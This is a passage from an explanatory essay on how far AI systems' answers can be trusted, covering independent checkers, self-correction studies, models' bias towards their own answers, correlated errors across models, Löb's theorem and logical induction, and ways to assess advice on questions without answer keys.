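A hospital might instead have a second system check the first. Suppose 70% of the first system's answers are right and the checker approves 95% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it would approve 665 of the 700 right ones. The value of its approval depends on how many of the 300 wrong ones it also approves.

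| Share of wrong answers approved | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Chance that an approved answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 665 | 60 | 92% |
| 80% | 665 | 240 | 73% |
| 95% | 665 | 285 | 70% |

A checker that approves 80% of the model's wrong answers shares most of its errors, so its approval raises the chance that an answer is right by only about three percentage points. A checker that approves 95% of wrong answers, the same rate as for right ones, adds nothing. The hospital can tell these checkers apart only by testing them on wrong answers, and it needs an outside source to know which answers are wrong.

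Adding checkers helps only if they fail on different answers. If two checkers each independently approve 20% of the wrong answers, an answer that both approve has a 98% chance of being right. If both checkers approve exactly the same answers, the chance stays at 92%.

### Models reviewing their own work

The easiest way to check a model's answer is to have the same model review it. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this by having models answer a question, review the answer and answer again, with no outside information. The share of right answers fell in nearly every case.

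| Model and questions | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

Some earlier studies that reported large gains from self-review had used the answer key to stop the process as soon as the answer was right. With that help, GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% on the common-sense questions. Random guessing could account for most of this gain. Each question has five options, so a model that replaced its wrong answers with random picks from the options it hadn't tried would reach about 88% after two rounds.

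The losses without the answer key vary more than the paper's title suggests. The request for a review may have caused GPT-3.5's sharp drop on common-sense questions by pushing it towards another plausible option. In mathematics, GPT-4-Turbo lost between one and seven right answers out of 200 after one review, depending on which of three wordings Huang and colleagues used for the request.

A model's accuracy can fall when it reviews its own answers, even if it has some ability to tell which are wrong. A fall in accuracy therefore doesn't establish Huang and colleagues' conclusion that models cannot properly judge whether their reasoning is correct. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, and on review it spoils 5% of its right answers and corrects 30% of its wrong ones. A wrong answer is six times as likely to be corrected as a right answer is to be spoiled, so the reviews contain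 information about which answers are wrong. But the model spoils 45 answers and corrects only 30, so its accuracy falls from 90% to 88.5%. This model should flag the answers it would change so that the user can check them, instead of replacing them itself.

Self-review also gets harder as a model improves, because its remaining mistakes tend to be the ones it is worst at detecting. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) summarises work by Li, who found that weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors than stronger models do.

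Repeating the review doesn't remove this limit. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model's answers stabilize over several rounds as its uncertainty falls, and gives this as the reason self-correction works. But a model could settle on a wrong answer, and its falling uncertainty would then look like confirmation. Debate between copies of one model didn't help much either in Huang and colleagues' experiments. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that produced nine answers over two rounds of debate got 83.0% of the mathematics questions right, while a majority vote among nine separate answers got 88.2%.

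### Trusting an answer because it is one's own

A model may fail to correct a mistake because it lacks the relevant knowledge or because it doesn't use the knowledge it has. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tried to separate these causes by varying where the same error appeared. The claim that 1 + 1 = 3 was placed either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, which the model then continued.

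The "blind spot" is the percentage by which a model's success rate falls when an error appears to be its own rather than the user's. A model that reached the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 28% of the time after its own would have a blind spot of 65%. The average for 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

Adding the word "Wait" after an error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models evidently could have corrected many of the errors they left in place. Tsui attributes the problem to training examples, which rarely show a writer noticing a mistake and correcting it. The median number of words such as "wait" and "however" per example was zero in ordinary training sets, but between 30 and 170 in two sets of text from reasoning models.

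Part of the blind spot may have little to do with judgement. A model has to reply to a user's message, but it can stop once its own reply contains an answer. Tsui acknowledges that the study's design can't separate the effect of who made the claim from the effect of where it appears in the conversation.

Planted errors are also easier to catch than real ones. When Tsui presented errors that models had actually made as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have been unable to recognise the rest wherever they appeared. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) is more encouraging, since every model tested recovered from some errors inserted into its reasoning. But success rates still fell by an average of 61.6 percentage points with such an error, excluding DeepSeek-R1. Training may help more with real errors,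 as Shao and colleagues' proof-writing model suggests.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found a similar bias in confidence. They gave six open models multiple-choice questions with an answer already filled in, either in the user's message or in the model's reply, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. On average, confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared in the model's reply, depending on the measure of confidence. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with gaps of 8 to 22 points. A tendency to agree with the user would, on its own, have produced the opposite gap.

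Knowing that a reliable source chose an answer is often a good reason to be more confident in it. If all we know is that a model gets 70% of four-option questions right, learning that it chose a particular option should raise our estimate that the option is correct from 25% to 70%. In the main test, however, the researchers inserted each of the four options in turn as the model's "own" answer, whether or not the model would have chosen it, so three quarters of these answers were wrong. We therefore can't infer from the size of the gap how overconfident the models are in answers they really give. But on school mathematics problems without answer options, the models were also 10 to 20 points more confident in answers that appeared in their own replies.

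A model that treats its own earlier answer as further evidence for that answer makes Roxanne's mistake. If the model considered everything it knew when it answered, the fact that it gave that answer is not further evidence.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as if the user had written it, then asking the model for its confidence. This improved calibration, but on questions where three quarters of the answers are wrong, almost anything that lowers confidence improves calibration. To help the nurse, the method would have to lower confidence more for wrong answers than for right ones. There is some sign that it does. Models gave some wrong answers a confidence near zero when the user supplied them, but up to 60% when the answers were in the models' own replies.

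### Models that make the same mistakes

Checking a model's answers with a different company's model should avoid any bias the first model has towards its own answers, but the two models may still make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs did so about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected if they picked among the three wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, pairs did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected at random.

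Random choice is a low standard for comparison because some wrong options are far more tempting than others, and people probably tend to choose the same ones too. Mistakes in an answer key would also make good models agree on answers that are marked wrong but are actually right. More worryingly, more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even after the researchers accounted for models from the same company. The errors of better checkers may therefore overlap more.

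Suppose a model and a checker each get 70% of four-option questions right, and the checker approves an answer when its own answer matches. If their errors are unrelated, both are right on 49% of questions and they agree on a wrong answer for 3%, so an approved answer has a 94% chance of being right. Now suppose the checker is wrong on 70% of the questions that the model gets wrong, and picks the same wrong option in 60% of those cases. Both are then right on 61% of questions and agree on a wrong answer for 12.6%, so an approved answer has only an 83% chance of being right. They also agree more often, which could make the check look better than it is.

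Adding more models helps less than we might expect. For 98.4% of questions about Colombian law, at least one of 15 models was right, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote that includes weak models can be less accurate than the best model even without shared mistakes, but the shared mistakes explain why the errors didn't cancel out.

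The same pattern appears when the answer is a number instead of an option. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared 15 small models on rough estimates of quantities. Their average errors on each question had correlations of 0.64 to 0.67 by measures that limit the effect of outliers. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others. Removing the 5.5% of questions that an audit flagged for possible mistakes in the answer key made little difference. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), errors in forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas the paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting because events that nobody could foresee cause errors in everyone's forecasts.

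A checker that uses different evidence is likely to be more useful than another model with much the same training. If a dosage system answers from memory, a simple program that looks up doses in the formulary will catch mistakes that many other models might share. The program would miss a misprint in the formulary, but the hospital could compare the formulary with another publisher's.

### What a formal system cannot prove about itself

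Mathematical logic has an exact result about whether a system can establish its own reliability. Let $T$ be a formal theory (a set of axioms and rules of proof that a computer can check) that includes basic arithmetic. We can encode proofs as numbers, so $T$ can express statements about its own proofs. Write $\Box P$ for the statement that $T$ proves $P$. If $T$ could establish that all its proofs are reliable, it would prove $\Box P \to P$, or "if $T$ proves $P$, then $P$", for every statement $P$.

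Martin Löb showed in 1955 that this is impossible for a consistent theory. Writing $\vdash$ for "proves", his theorem is

$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box P \to P), \text{ then } T \vdash P .$$

So $T$ can prove that a proof of $P$ would be trustworthy only if it can already prove $P$. If $T$ could prove this for every statement, it would prove every statement, including 0 = 1, and would be inconsistent. The theorem follows from Kurt Gödel's earlier result that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency.

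1. Suppose $T$ proves $\Box P \to P$.
2. Make a new theory, $T'$, by adding to $T$ the axiom that $P$ is false. Since $P$ would be true if $T$ proved it, $T'$ proves that $T$ does not prove $P$.
3. If $T'$ contained a contradiction, $T$ could prove $P$ by assuming that $P$ is false and deriving that contradiction. This argument needs only basic arithmetic, so $T'$ can prove it. Together with step 2, it gives a proof in $T'$ that $T'$ is consistent.
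4. By Gödel's theorem, $T'$ must then be inconsistent.
5. The assumption that $P$ is false therefore leads to a contradiction in $T$, which means that $T$ proves $P$.

This limits what $T$ can prove, not how reliable it is. Every statement $T$ proves may be true, and a stronger theory may be able to prove this, although it can't prove the same about itself. Mathematicians trust Lean's kernel, for example, because people have checked it, not because of anything Lean proves about itself.

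The theorem also doesn't apply directly to language models, which aren't formal theories and can output almost any claim about themselves. It matters more for a hypothetical agent that acts only on what it can prove. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff pointed out in 2013 that such an agent would have trouble approving a successor that uses the same proof system, because it couldn't prove in general that the successor's theorems were true.

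An agent that deals in probabilities can trust itself to a large extent. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them day by day as it receives more proofs. They compare the probabilities to prices in a market. The algorithm sets them so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such an algorithm eventually comes to trust its later judgements. Roughly, for a statement $\varphi$, a day $n$ and a later day $m$,

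$$\Pr\nolimits_n\bigl(\varphi \mid \Pr\nolimits_m(\varphi) > p\bigr) \gtrsim p .$$

If the algorithm learned that it would later give a theorem a probability above 90%, it would immediately give the theorem at least about 90%. It also becomes nearly certain that its axioms yield no contradiction in any proof up to a given length, even when there are far too many such proofs to check. Neither result conflicts with Löb's theorem, because giving a statement a high probability is different from proving it.

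These guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that takes, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. Its self-trust also depends on feedback. A separate process keeps supplying it with proven statements, which are used to correct bad probabilities as an answer key is used to correct wrong answers. Logical induction shows that self-trust can be consistent and well-founded, but not that a system can achieve it without finding out whether it was right.

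### Questions without an answer key

Many important questions never produce feedback that shows whether an answer was right. A hospital can find out whether a dose was correct, but it has no test for how much weight to give a patient's wishes when they conflict with the patient's health. If people want an AI system's advice on such questions, they may have to judge the system by its record on questions whose answers can be checked.

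*Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog for the research organisation Forethought, describes Carl Shulman's plan for future systems much more capable than people. Developers would train several systems to follow different "epistemic constitutions", or general approaches to forming beliefs. One might give more weight to intuitions, another to simple theories, and a third to fitting the data closely. The developers would see which system did best on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting. They would then ask that system questions without checkable answers and trust its conclusions.

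The plan has some appeal because people already seem to do something similar. Nobody can observe a star that has moved beyond the visible universe, but we are confident that it still exists. We base this confidence on physical theories that have succeeded where we can test them, and those theories give us no reason to think that stars vanish when we can no longer see them.

Bentham's Bulldog raises the main objection, that good reasoning may differ between checkable and uncheckable questions. Finding the simplest theory that fits the data might be most of what matters in science, while answering moral questions correctly might depend on starting with the right intuitions. A contest on checkable questions would then reward the wrong skill for moral ones. He replies that training may produce accurate intuitions in general, partly because advanced systems may lack human biases, and that no other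 plan seems likely to do better.

The objection is serious because constitutions that do equally well on checkable questions can still differ in ways that matter. Suppose two constitutions are identical except that one gives more weight to moral intuitions about particular cases and the other to general moral principles. They would score the same in mathematics and forecasting, so the contest would give no reason to prefer one over the other. It could be more informative about habits that matter in both ethics and checkable fields, such as noticing a gap in an argument or changing one's mind in response to a good objection.

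Evidence from current models gives some reason for caution. Yax and colleagues found that, on unfamiliar subjects, models trained to predict their own accuracy tended to predict their consistency instead. Such a model would probably be confident in any moral answer it gave consistently. Researchers could test Shulman's plan more directly by choosing between constitutions on mathematics and science alone, then checking whether the winner also did best in a very different field whose answers they had kept hidden. Success would be encouraging, but that field would still have known answers to check against, which moral questions may not have.

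Bentham's Bulldog also suggests comparing several systems and trusting the conclusions they agree on. Their agreement would be good evidence if they had reached those conclusions independently. But systems trained on much the same human writing might share its moral mistakes, as current models share mistakes about law.

The post describes a further plan in which philosophers grade the reasoning of AI systems, and the best of these systems grade the next generation. The graders would assess the quality of an argument, not whether they agreed with its conclusion, so they would need to judge how well the argument supports the conclusion separately from whether the conclusion is true. The plan also assumes that people can recognise better philosophy than they can produce, and that each generation of systems can do the same.

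### Imitating philosophers

Wei Dai, in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, doubts that anyone could confirm that such a system was good enough. He describes philosophy as what people do with questions they have no established method for answering. A proof can settle a dispute in mathematics, but in philosophy someone can always offer another argument, and no fixed number of rounds may be enough. He compares this to a computer that may keep revising its output and eventually stops at the correct answer, but never signals that it has stopped, so someone watching can't tell whether the current answer is final.

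A developer could train a model to imitate how philosophers reason. Dai divides this reasoning into proposing new ideas and arguments, evaluating them, and changing how one proposes and evaluates them in light of past arguments. He thinks a model might learn to evaluate arguments. But there are few examples of people proposing important new ideas to learn from, and the changes in how philosophers think mostly can't be observed. Unless we better understand what philosophers are doing, he sees no good way to know whether a model would reach the same conclusions they would in the long run.

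One reader replied that researchers could build a series of improving models and compare them with each other and with human reasoning held out from training. If the models kept agreeing, confidence in them would grow. Dai answered that the models might fail on whole classes of problems that nobody has thought to test. This is a version of the generality problem in which both the relevant class of question and the success rate on it are unknown.

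People may not meet Dai's demanding standard either. He thinks individuals working alone have little chance of reaching justified high confidence on many philosophical problems, even after a lifetime of work. His argument is a stronger reason to distrust a model's final verdict than to avoid using the model to find objections, because people can assess the objections themselves.

### Testing how far a recommendation extends

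Everyday advice often has no answer key either. In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, Vardi and Sedoc (2026) propose testing a model's recommendation, such as a laptop over a tablet for college students, by varying the question and seeing when the recommendation changes. They use "warrant" for how widely a recommendation is supported.

| Change to the question | Example | Rating if the recommendation first changes here |
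|---|---|---|
| None | Ask ten more times | No warrant |
| Wording only | List the tablet first, or ask which is worse | No warrant |
| A narrower case | Ask about engineering students | Conditional warrant |
| A broader or related case | Ask about high-school students | Basic warrant |

A recommendation that stays the same under every change gets a rating of strong warrant. Users can use the ratings to decide what to look into next. If a rating is conditional, for example, they might try to find out which kind of student needs the device.

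Vardi and Sedoc rated seven models' answers to 100 such questions. They rated 25 of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers and 81 of Llama 3.1 8B's as having no warrant. The models' stated confidence sometimes differed greatly from these ratings. Two models were 100% confident about whether a musician should sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat one, but they changed their answers when asked again. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 45% confident about whether Spanish or Russian is more useful to learn, but its answer passed every test.

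Vardi and Sedoc had no correct answers to compare against, so they checked whether people agreed more on questions where the models' ratings were higher. They did for six of the seven models, with correlations from 0.37 to 0.59. But agreement among people is a poor substitute for truth. Twenty-two people split 12 to 10 on whether an electric car or a train uses less energy per person, while both Claude models' answers got the highest rating. The models may have had information that the people lacked.

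The tests share a weakness with Roxanne's, because every reading comes from the model under test. Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a "stubborn" model that never changed its recommendations would be rated as having strong warrant for all of them. A low rating is therefore more informative than a high one, at least when only the wording has changed, since contradictory answers to the same question can't all be right.

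The ratings were also tested on 40 questions that experts had sorted into the four categories in advance. The models' ratings matched the experts' categories on 30% to 60% of the questions, compared with 25% by chance. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, and its ratings matched on all ten questions that the experts had put in the strong warrant category. On the 30 questions where the experts preferred one option, every recommendation that stayed the same when the questions were repeated and reworded agreed with the experts. This is good evidence that the models' advice wasn't merely consistent, although the sample is small and the test used the experts' judgements as an answer key. On questions that divide experts, a high rating would still show only that the model keeps giving the same advice.
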